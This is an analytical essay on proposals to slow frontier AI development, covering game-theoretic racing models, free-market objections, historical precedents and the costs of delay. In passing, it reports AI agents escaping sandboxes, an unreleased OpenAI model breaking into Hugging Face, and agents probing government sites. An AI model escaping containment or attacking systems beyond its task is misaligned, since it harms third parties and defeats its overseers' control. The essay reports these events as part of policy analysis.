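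The economist Samuel Hammond argues that people need time to adapt to each new AI model. Until now, he says, the human work needed to produce each model has left a gap before the next one, which researchers have used to test the model and everyone else has used to repair their defences. Fully automating that work would close the gap. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Hammond predicts that improvements as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, which used to take three to six months, will come at least once a day. He wants AI companies to create artificial "buffers" between steps. His forecast may well be too aggressive. He also extrapolated from release dates that a new frontier model would appear roughly every day by January 2027. Public releases are far below that rate, though he expected companies to keep most new models private by then.

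Dean Ball, the OpenAI signatory who wanted a plan for slowing down, is less alarmed and asks for less. He and most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

This version of the case is much easier to defend than a general call to slow AI. A limit set above today's speed would do almost no harm if the explosion never came, because no company would ever reach it. The weakness is that, if Hammond is right about daily leaps, a regulator would have to notice the acceleration and apply the limit within days, which is why the July letter asked for the tools in advance. Amodei's September request goes further than Ball's, because he wants companies to improve models more slowly than they do now.

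### A race between two companies

According to the July letter, the companies have failed to slow down on their own because of "intense competitive pressure." Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Whether the situation fits that description depends on how much the companies value each outcome.

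Suppose two equally matched companies must each either slow down or race. The table shows one company's payoffs in three versions of the game, where higher numbers are better. The rival faces the same payoffs.

| Outcome for the company | Racing pays | Racing alone is dangerous | All racing is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races, the rival slows | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
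| Both race | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| It slows, the rival races | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When racing gives a company an advantage, two rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival slows, a company gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better by one point either way, so both companies race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing together. A promise to slow does not help, because each company does better by breaking it, but a government rule does. If the government fined any company that raced, and the fine took away 1.5 points, racing would be worth 2.5 if the rival slowed and 0.5 if the rival raced. Slowing would still be worth 3 and 1, so it would be better in both cases.

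Now suppose racing alone is worth only 2.5, perhaps because a company that rushes ahead is likely to lose control of its own models. Each company then does better by matching its rival. If the rival slows, slowing is worth 3 and racing 2.5, but if the rival races, slowing is worth 1 and racing 2. The situation is stable if both companies slow or both race, and which happens depends on how much each trusts the other to slow. If *p* is the probability that the rival slows, slowing is worth 1 + 2*p* on average and racing is worth 2 + 0.5*p*, so slowing is better on average when *p* is above two-thirds.

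Economists call this an assurance game, and embedded evaluators who could confirm that the rival was keeping its word might be enough to solve it without a law. But trust is harder to maintain among more companies. Suppose a company has five rivals, and any one of them could spoil the slowdown by racing. Even if each rival is 90% likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

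A voluntary agreement may also need the government's permission, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Hammond suggests an agreement modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Companies would get a narrow antitrust exemption so that they could share safety practices, pay for outside evaluation and follow a common protocol for delays. The government would then be allowing a slowdown that the companies had agreed on, not ordering one. The fourth premise is therefore too strong. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma need a government that compels them to slow down, but in an assurance game, a government that permits and verifies the slowdown could be enough.

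Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, rejects the dilemma. He does not think it is rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier company now, given how dangerous the situation is and because one company stopping makes it easier for others to stop. He gives no payoffs, but the last column of the table fits his view. Racing together is worth only 0.5, so a company does better by slowing even if its rival races. The fine of 1.5 produced the same payoffs, so enough danger would have the same effect as a law. Irving still thinks coordination within the industry would be far better than stopping alone, and laws and treaties better still, but he fears they could take years.

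The 1 for slowing alone is the doubtful number in that column. If a rival's model escapes and does enormous damage, it harms the careful company too. Slowing alone is worth more than racing together only if one racer is much less dangerous than two, or if the rival soon slows down as well. Irving's argument holds only if one of these is true. Mowshowitz did not agree with him in August, but wrote that he was a lot less confident about this than he had been two weeks earlier.

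### "You could just stop"

The most common complaint about the July letter was that its signatories were asking the government to do something they could do themselves. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collected several versions. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mocked them for begging the government to stop their own work, and Samira Khan accused them of signalling moral superiority without acting. The newsletter predicted that people outside the industry would interpret "competitive pressure" as unwillingness to stop making money while rivals continued to. It also said that co-founders and chief scientists could have proposed a date or draft criteria. Some have since done so, with Amodei proposing a speed limit and Pachocki proposing perplexity limits.

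Vie McCoy, one of the signatories, replied that the letter asks government for something the companies cannot do alone, since no single company can slow its rivals, let alone Chinese ones. And if the letter asks only for a plan, as Ball says, signatories can keep working in the meantime without contradicting themselves. Both replies are persuasive for an ordinary engineer, who can resign but cannot make the company train its models more slowly. They are less persuasive for Amodei or Pachocki, who have real influence over the pace at their own companies. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the labs "could choose to stop."

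OpenAI has slowed down on its own more than once. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it imposed strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", and Altman said the breach had forced it to pause training. On 18 August the company announced that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described this as a pause in some of its training.

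OpenAI paused training a second time in late September, after agents had escaped a sandbox again. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the first incident were insufficient. This time the agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI had also held back Astra in August because of its cyber capabilities, and Anthropic later adopted its 14-day wait and postponed its next training run.

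These episodes refute the third premise as the letter's supporters usually state it. A company will slow down alone when it has just had a frightening failure and the delay is short. This fits the second and third versions of the game, in which a visible accident makes racing look less valuable. The episodes offer less support for Irving's hope that others would follow. Anthropic's delay came months after OpenAI's first pause, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

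The pauses also show the limits of leaving the decision to each company. OpenAI decided for itself when its fixes were good enough. It released Astra after the August announcement, and within about five weeks of that announcement its agents had escaped again. None of these measures came close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. With rivals so close behind, a company that took an extra year on its own would probably lose its place at the frontier, and none has offered to do so.

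## Why do Adam Thierer and other free-market critics object?

Companies rarely slow down for long by themselves, so supporters of pacing want a government to make them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thinks officials should not have that power, a position he took well before the July letter. In April 2023, after an earlier open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, he co-wrote a reply for the American Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank. The reply urged governments to manage AI risks with "the legal, regulatory, and informal tools at hand" instead of freezing development.

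### Permissionless innovation and the 1990s internet

Thierer starts from permissionless innovation, the principle that the law should allow new technology by default and regulate it only after someone has shown harm. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which generally restricts a technology until a regulator has approved it. Precaution does harm that is easy to miss, because nobody sees the products, jobs and growth that a refusal prevented. It also interrupts learning, because people find out what is dangerous or useful by trying things and correcting their mistakes. Thierer believes regulation cut this process short for nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation.

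Thierer's model is American internet policy in the 1990s. In written testimony to a House subcommittee in September 2025, he said that Congress had let digital technology be "born free" (Thierer, 2025). He credits decisions such as the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Clinton administration's 1997 framework for electronic commerce. He doubts that the United States would have led the industry if 50 "State Computer Bureaus" had licensed every aspect of computing. In his account, Europe regulated first and fell behind. He writes in the R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future* that Europe and the United States were roughly level in talent three decades ago, but 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are now American.

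This history shows that the internet could flourish without licences. It is weaker evidence that light regulation caused the American lead, since the United States also had more venture capital and a large market with one main language. In 2025 the R Street Institute said the policy succeeded because Congress didn't try to solve every hypothetical concern before allowing innovation online. That approach makes sense if most problems can be dealt with later. A badly run website in 1996 could harm its visitors, but its owner or a court could take it down. A frontier model that had copied itself onto other people's computers would be much harder to remove.

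### From state laws to a "global AI gatekeeper"

Thierer's 2025 testimony is mostly about which level of government should regulate AI, and hardly about how fast AI should improve. Legislators across the country had more than 1,000 AI bills pending, including over 130 in New York, and he wanted Congress to override the states. The July letter raised the question of pace. According to The AI Daily Brief, he thought it outrageous that America's two leading labs wanted the government to push for pacing constraints on the whole sector. The newsletter lists his post under the description "Calling for a global AI gatekeeper is a very troubling development" and reports that he expected a global body to weaken the United States without restraining China.

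The letter asked for tools and did not propose a gatekeeper, but Thierer's inference is plausible. Tools that can slow every frontier company in the world are useless unless some institution has the authority to use them, and the letter's supporters should be able to name that institution.

Thierer discussed the subject again in August with Shane Tews of AEI and Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech. R Street Institute's *AI Governance and Open Models* (2026) introduces their discussion with the question of who should decide when a new model is safe enough to reach the market. That question concerns releases, but most pacing proposals concern training and internal use. Thierer's point about learning is therefore stronger against requiring a licence for release than against Amodei's speed limit, which would not stop the public from using a new model while its developer waited to use it to build the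 next one.

R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026), which Thierer wrote with Nicholas Thielman in June, opposes a bill that would give the federal government significant control of AI companies through ownership. Pacing would leave the companies in private hands, so the essay's objections to public ownership don't apply to it. A government that owned part of an AI company might even want it to go faster, since the government would share the profits. But an agency that can block a training run has some control without owning any shares, so two of the essay's other objections do apply to pacing: that government control would make America lose its lead and that it would hold back useful innovation.

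### Can a regulator know the right speed?

An official choosing the right speed for AI development would have to weigh the benefits of better models against the chance of accidents that nobody has yet seen. Thierer's emphasis on trial and error belongs to a long tradition of doubting that a central authority can make such a judgement. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among many people, so no planner can collect it all.

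The pacing proposals do little to ease this doubt. Amodei's waiting period and the computing cap suggested by Larsen and Dean are both first guesses. Leicht thinks the idea of pacing is popular for good reason, but he finds it much easier to endorse in general than to defend any of the flawed mechanisms for doing it.

But the companies don't know the right speed either. A company knows roughly what a delay would cost it, but has much less reason to count the risk that its models impose on everyone else. Hayek relied on prices to bring scattered knowledge together, and the risk of losing control of an AI system has no market price. The speed set by competition is therefore weak evidence about whether that risk is worth taking.

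Regulators also need to know less to apply some rules than others. They have to choose a number to set a waiting period or a computing cap, but not to require safety cases. They still have to recognise good evidence in a safety case, which is hard, but easier than working out the best speed for a whole industry.

The legal researchers Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, accept much of the critics' pessimism. They expect AI to be harder to regulate than earlier technologies, which regulators often handled badly. They also point out that experts tend to underestimate exponential growth until it is too late to respond well. In early 2020, some epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu. The International Energy Agency spent more than a decade predicting that solar power's growth would level off or fall, while the industry grew about 25% a year.

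Waiting for clear evidence is risky for the same reason. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would become 32 times as long in the 18 months a government might need to pass a law and set up an agency. Winter and Bullock would avoid overregulating now while building the government's capacity to act later. This seems to me the best answer to the objection that officials know too little to regulate AI, because independent testing and trained inspectors would supply some of the knowledge they lack.

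Thierer thinks some officials are better informed than others. One of his reasons for opposing state regulation of frontier models is that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available to federal officials.

### Do governments give powers back?

Free-market critics' best example of government overreach dates from 12 June 2026. Amazon had warned officials that a jailbreak, a way around a model's guardrails, could expose Fable's cyber capabilities. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. The export-control order covered foreign nationals even inside the United States, and Anthropic decided it could comply only by blocking everyone.

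Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, and Adam Thierer had opposed a proposal by Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, to license frontier models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The administration backed away from that idea, but in *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, Chilson and Thierer (2026) thought the country might now be heading for something far worse. They were not defending Anthropic's views on regulation. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes their prediction that unexplained orders would make companies "slow-walk new models". They objected to a "Sword of Damocles over every lab's head". Londoño (2026) made a similar comparison in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

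Although the restrictions were temporary, the government kept the power to impose them. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* predicted that once a government had started licensing AI releases, it was unlikely to stop. The AI Daily Brief wrote that governments do not give back the power they are handed, but acknowledged that the risk might be worth taking because only governments can coordinate internationally.

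History supports the weaker claim that governments give powers back slowly. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let investigators demand business records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. It set the provision to expire at the end of 2005, but kept renewing it, with changes, until it lapsed in 2020. On the other hand, Thierer's testimony cites the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which ended the federal control of fares and routes that had begun in 1938. An expiry date in a pacing law would help, but only if Congress let it take effect.

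A better reply is that the June order needed no new law, because officials used export-control powers they already had. Blocking a pacing bill would leave those powers in place. A statute could instead define what evidence justifies an order, require officials to publish their reasons, give companies a quick appeal, and set an end date. Amodei asks for a defined process for much the same reason. For the statute to protect companies, though, Congress would also have to stop officials from using export controls to bypass it, because otherwise the new law would only add to their powers.

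Thierer has complained about the lack of legislation too. In August he called the situation "the worst of all worlds", with arbitrary governance by the executive and a dysfunctional Congress, according to R Street Institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI is still missing* (2026). In 2023 he wrote that bureaucracy should give way to "adhocracy", meaning solutions that people cobble together as problems arise, but he had in mind mostly voluntary coordination, not sudden orders. However, frightened officials also improvise, and they tend to use whatever power is most readily available.

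The Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined the July letter's claims and published 23 recommendations in response. A summary of that work, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, argues for some preparation now, both because of the direct risks from AI and because a political backlash against it could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

### Could existing law and liability handle the harm?

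Free-market critics accept that AI companies should obey the law. In testimony to another House committee in May 2025, Thierer quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's view that existing consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they do to anything else. He wants authorities to enforce such laws after harm occurs, instead of requiring audits or permission beforehand.

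Liability has an advantage over a government limit on the pace of AI development. A company that expects to pay for the damage its model causes has a reason to prevent it and can use its own detailed knowledge to decide how, so no official has to estimate the right pace. This works well for harms that are fairly common, easy to trace and small enough for the company to pay for, such as a hiring tool that discriminates or a chatbot that leaks customers' records.

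Liability works badly for very large harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected bill is only $1 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it reason to spend only a tenth of what the risk justifies on prevention. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but the government would then be setting a condition for developing a model.

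Lawsuits are also slow, and they need a surviving victim who can prove who caused the harm. Amodei would keep liability alongside a pacing law but does not think it is enough. If the botnet he fears took over the internet, a verdict years later might compensate some victims but would not undo the attack.

Congress helped the internet grow in the 1990s partly by passing Section 230, a part of the Telecommunications Act that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. A policy that relied on liability to restrain AI companies would therefore be stricter than the 1990s policy that Thierer holds up as a model.

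Laws about how people use AI also leave a gap, because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased and was being tested at the time. Ordinary liability could still apply to OpenAI in such a case, but a rule about AI in hiring or medicine could not. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed that frontier AI statutes cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses. Dean Ball later signed the July letter.

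### Should the companies solve it themselves?

Two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, Bronwyn Howell of AEI told AI leaders to "look within for solutions" instead of leaving the matter to politicians (*Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, 2026). OpenAI's two pauses give her some support, though both followed security failures. Her approach is more promising if companies mainly need to trust one another than if each gains by racing regardless of what the others do.

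In December, Howell (2026) widened the argument in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, arguing that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers cannot and should not be expected to do it alone. This usefully corrects a debate that concentrates on a handful of companies. A bank can decide whether an AI agent may move its customers' money, and a hospital can decide whether one may prescribe drugs, but neither can do much about the design of the next model. Hugging Face was harmed by an OpenAI test in which it took no part, and good defences limited the damage but did not keep the agents out.

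### Who should have to prove their case?

When evidence is scarce, whoever has the burden of proof usually loses. Thierer puts the burden on those who want to restrict a technology, and complains that European regulation treats entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent". Amodei's capability thresholds would put it on the developer. The comparison with a criminal trial only partly fits. Courts presume innocence because punishing an innocent person is a grave wrong, but a company that has to wait for approval has not been convicted of anything. Societies already ask oil platform operators and drug makers to show that their platforms and drugs are safe.

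How much proof to require depends largely on whether the harm can be undone. As an invented example, suppose a restriction does 1 unit of harm and would prevent a harm of *H* units that otherwise has probability *p*. The restriction is worth having if *pH* is greater than 1. For an accident that does 10 units of harm before someone corrects it, *p* must be above 10%. For a permanent loss of 1,000 units, *p* only has to be above 0.1%. If the restriction would stop only half of such accidents, these thresholds double to 20% and 0.2%. Someone could therefore sensibly support permissionless innovation for most software and precaution for systems that might escape human control.

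Anyone can use the same arithmetic to justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster. Thierer warns against this, calling it "threat inflation", and wants people to keep the word "existential" for threats to humanity's continued existence. He also argues that sweeping restrictions can create dangers by provoking conflict between countries or depriving society of technologies that would reduce other risks. The calculation should include those dangers too, so the harm from a restriction may be much more than 1.

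Two of the disagreements are factual. The first is about how quickly AI will improve. IFP's researchers found empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but were less sure how much this would speed up capabilities or create severe risks. The second is about whether people could recover from a serious failure. Thierer's position looks strong if dangerous abilities arrive gradually and early failures stay small, because trial and error should then work reasonably well. But if a model can go from making containable mistakes to making irreversible ones within a few weeks, there is no time to learn from errors, as his approach requires.

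People who agreed about all of this could still disagree about pacing because they value things differently. Some would give up a lot of progress to avoid a 1% chance of catastrophe, while others would accept that risk. Some value the freedom to build for its own sake. They could also disagree about whom to trust. Axios described a choice between companies with huge commercial incentives and governments that might make important decisions in secret.

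Samuel Hammond, the economist who wants buffers between AI models, disputes the idea that restraint and liberty are opposed. He argues that liberal order began with shared restraint. People become more secure, and so freer, when everyone gives up settling disputes by force. The analogy helps explain why a company might welcome a limit that also binds its rivals. But it does not show that AI development is enough like violence to be treated the same way, and Thierer would presumably say that building software is not wrong until it hurts someone.

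### What regulation does Thierer accept?

Thierer is less opposed to regulation than his reaction to the letter suggests. His writings since 2023 support or allow several kinds of government action:

- **Federal oversight of frontier models.** He told Congress in 2025 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation should oversee the safety and security of these models, and that Congress could give them more authority and money.
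- **Enforcement after harm.** States could continue to police harmful uses of AI under laws that apply to everyone.
- **Precaution for specific dangers.** His example is pervasive automated policing with facial recognition.
- **Agreements on malicious uses.** He thinks international accords can help with some of these, although he rejects a global regulator. In a draft chapter, *Existential Risks & Global Governance Issues around AI & Robotics*, he also accepts that one or two countries may have to act alone when a threat to national security is clear and immediate.
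- **Soft law.** This means standards and professional norms that companies follow without a legal command.

Amodei now wants a centre to judge whether a model's safeguards match its capabilities, and it appears to be the one Thierer named in 2025, under a new name. Thierer could probably accept federal testing of frontier models, and perhaps embedded evaluators if companies admitted them voluntarily, as Anthropic has. He does not say in his testimony whether the extra authority should include the power to stop a training run, but his opposition to licensing and pauses suggests he would oppose it. Without that power, the government could examine a dangerous model but could not stop its developer from building the next one.

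## Can AI be slowed, and what would delay cost?

Thierer doubts that officials can choose the right speed for AI. Tamay Besiroglu and his colleagues at the company Mechanize doubt that anyone can control where the technology ends up. They think governments can at most postpone highly capable AI, and that delay hurts the people who would have benefited from it sooner.

### Mechanize's case

Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI models practise, and sells them to the leading AI companies. A model might have to add a feature to a program or fix a bug, and the simulation grades its work. The AI company then uses the grades as rewards to train the model through reinforcement learning. Mechanize's long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. Its founders, Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, previously worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and *You Better Mechanize* notes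 that many people were unhappy about the move. According to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025), Mechanize was reportedly working with Anthropic. A slowdown in frontier training would probably hurt Mechanize's sales, which is a reason to check its arguments carefully but not to dismiss them.

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes those arguments most fully. The essay compares humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. Its first piece of evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in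 1876. Isolated societies also develop in similar ways. Aztec and Spanish societies had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, cities on a grid, taxes and professional armies.

Barnett and colleagues also point to failed attempts to control technology. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press without stopping Protestantism, and Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years. They conclude that nobody can suppress a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. They expect AI to offer one, because machines could in principle do any task, so a country that refused it would fall far behind. They also think people should speed up full automation because it would bring enormous wealth and longer lives.

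The essay appeared nine months before the July letter and does not discuss pacing rules. Its argument is much stronger against a permanent ban on superintelligence, which Sanders wants, than against a slowdown. It concedes that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". Mechanize would therefore have to object to pacing mainly on the grounds that the delay isn't worth it.

### Is the course of technology fixed?

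Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied to the essay point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He observes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. He also argues that people steered energy technology, because governments and investors paid for renewable power long before it could compete with coal.

His most serious charge is that nobody could prove Mechanize wrong, because any technology that arrives can be said to have offered a decisive advantage, and any that people give up can be said to have lacked one. That is a little unfair, since the essay does make a prediction about technologies with quick, large and irreplaceable benefits. But Mechanize has to explain away several exceptions, arguing that nuclear power had good substitutes and that human cloning would take decades to bring benefits. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* adds that Mechanize ignores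 the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together.

Simultaneous invention is also weaker evidence than it seems. Bell and Gray both invented the telephone soon after its ingredients became available, but nobody was restricting those ingredients. One of the main ingredients of AI is computing power. The essay estimates that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later. If computing power largely determines when a model can appear, a government that limits it can influence the date.

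Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) notes that Alexander Fleming saw mould killing bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illness. If such a valuable drug could go undeveloped for eleven years when nobody was trying to stop it, deliberately delaying AI should be possible too. Grace also criticises people who assume that a delay is worthless because it cannot last forever.

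### Three cases of restraint

The pause in recombinant DNA research is the mildest case. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. Researchers largely complied until February 1975, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, replaced the halt with precautions based on the danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and soon began to relax them. The halt itself lasted about seven months and seems to have done little harm. Scientists had bacteria making human insulin by 1978, and American regulators approved it for patients in 1982.

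Nuclear power is the case in which delay did the most harm. In the United States, regulators, courts and local opponents made reactors slower and costlier to build during the 1970s, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 hardened the opposition. High interest rates and weak growth in electricity demand also discouraged utilities from building them. The federal regulator authorised no new reactors for more than three decades, until 2012. France, meanwhile, built enough reactors to supply most of its electricity. American utilities burned more coal and gas instead, which pollute the air. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide since 1971. The reactors that Americans never built would have prevented more deaths, though nobody can say exactly how many.

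Human germline editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. In December 2015, an international summit of scientists called it irresponsible to use the technique to make babies until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Many countries also ban it. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twin girls, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Restraint has otherwise largely held for about eleven years, and Grace points out that countries arrived at it without explicit coordination. Holding back has probably done little harm so far, because editing can still cause unintended changes and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead.

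Mechanize could reply that scientists soon resumed work on recombinant DNA, that nuclear power had substitutes, and that edited children would take a generation to give a country any advantage. None of the three cases shows that people can permanently give up a technology as immediately profitable as AI. But pacing requires only delay, and the cases show that people can delay a valuable technology by months or decades.

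How a slowdown begins also seems to affect how it ends. Berg's group called for a conference along with the halt, which gave scientists an occasion to reconsider it. The 30-year gap in American reactor construction was unplanned and had no agreed review point. A pacing law could follow the example of Berg's group by setting a review date and naming the evidence that would justify speeding up again.

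Precaution can also block something useful for a long time without attracting much attention. Grace writes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while 500,000 people worldwide died of strep A each year. The ban did not cause all those deaths, since researchers still had no licensed vaccine many years after it ended. But if it delayed a working vaccine by even one year, that delay could cause a very large number of deaths.

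### What does a year of delay cost?

The case for hurrying is mainly about people alive now. Barnett, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, expects AI to bring billions of them faster medical progress and much greater prosperity (*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, 2026). Medical progress is easier than prosperity to weigh against a catastrophe, because it also involves lives.

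About 0.8% of the world's people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths. A year's delay would then lead to the deaths of 0.4% of people, or a little over 30 million. Suppose also that AI might cause a catastrophe that kills everyone, and that a year of safety work would make this less likely. Each percentage point of reduction in that risk saves 1% of people on average. Counting only people now alive, the delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.4 percentage points.

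A shorter delay needs a smaller reduction in risk to justify it. If one of Amodei's 90-day waits delayed every benefit of AI by 90 days, 0.1% of people would die as a result, so the wait would need to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The one-year delay that Larsen and Dean expect from their computing cap would need to lower it by 0.4 points.

Whether that is plausible depends heavily on how large the risk is to begin with:

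| Chance of catastrophe without the delay | Share of that risk a one-year delay must remove |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 1% | 40% |
| 0.4% | All of it |
| 0.1% | No reduction would be enough |

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at around 40%. Given that estimate, he should support a year's delay even if it barely reduces the risk. Someone who agrees with him on everything else, including how much each life matters, but puts the chance at 0.1% should oppose the delay even if it would eliminate the risk.

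If future generations count, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify delay. Suppose 100 billion people will live in the future unless a catastrophe prevents it, and each matters as much as one of the 8 billion alive today. A year's delay still loses about 30 million lives, but the catastrophe would now take 108 billion, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.03 percentage points. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites a far more extreme conclusion, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom reached two decades ago, that lowering existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of over 10 million years. The reasoning is that a civilisation that might last a billion years loses only 1% of its future by waiting 10 million. Barnett objects that people almost never reason this way outside debates about AI. That is a fair objection to a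 10-million-year delay, but most people do care to some extent whether their grandchildren will exist.

A year's delay now would mean about one more year of preventable deaths in total, even if the benefits of AI arrive slowly. Suppose new cures take 20 years to reach everyone after AI discovers them. Few people would have received the cures in the first year, but the delay also pushes back every later stage of the rollout, so most of the additional deaths would come in later years.

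The loss is smaller if something other than frontier AI is holding up the cures. If the main obstacle is the time needed to build clinics and train doctors, and that work continues during the slowdown, a year's delay in AI might delay the cures by only three months. The slowdown would then break even at 0.1 points. People could also keep finding new uses for existing models. One commenter on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* expects economic growth to rise comfortably above 5% a year even if AI never becomes more intelligent than it will be in 2027.

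The case for delay fails if delay does not reduce the risk. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has invested in Mechanize, responded to Sanders by asking "Pause to do what?" He also argued that a pause could make an AI takeover more likely. If developers learned nothing useful in the extra year, the delay would have no benefit, and 0.4% of people would still die because of it. If the most careful companies stopped while others continued, the risk could rise.

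Anyone answering Patel has to say when a slowdown would happen and what people would do with the extra time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that extra time is most valuable just before AI acquires a dangerous ability, partly because AI can help most with safety research at that point. It warns that waiting at this stage also gives thieves longer to steal a model's parameters. This favours slowing down near dangerous thresholds, with better security, over slowing down evenly throughout development.

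People disagree about how much safer a year's delay would make AI. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. At the same rate, a ten-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 4% of people, or more than 300 million, so it would have to lower the risk by 4 percentage points to make up for them. That would be easy to justify if the risk started at 40% but impossible if it started at 3%.

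Advanced AI might also protect people from other disasters. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a delay leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers such as engineered diseases. If those dangers had a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone, and AI would remove them, the break-even figure would rise from 0.4 to 0.5 points.

### What do the formal models add?

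Two longer analyses give quite different impressions of how much risk is worth taking. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones of Stanford University weighs extinction risk mainly against higher incomes. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. A 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should continue. With a 2% chance of extinction, the expected loss is 12%, so society should stop at once.

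As people get richer, they have more to lose and extra income matters less to them. Jones describes how quickly income loses its value with a number called risk aversion. At 1, each doubling of income brings the same increase in wellbeing. At 2 or above, wellbeing has a ceiling that even infinite income cannot exceed. He made up the extinction risks, but they show how sensitive the answer is:

| Risk aversion | Years of AI use at 1% risk a year | Total extinction risk accepted | At 2% risk a year |
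|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | Stop at once |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | Stop at once |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | Stop at once |

The main exception is longer life. Even a cautious society may accept a large risk if AI also reduces deaths, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra income does. *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* reports that a fairly risk-averse society might accept a double-digit chance of extinction if AI could double lifespans. This is a good reason to base the break-even calculation on deaths and leave out income.

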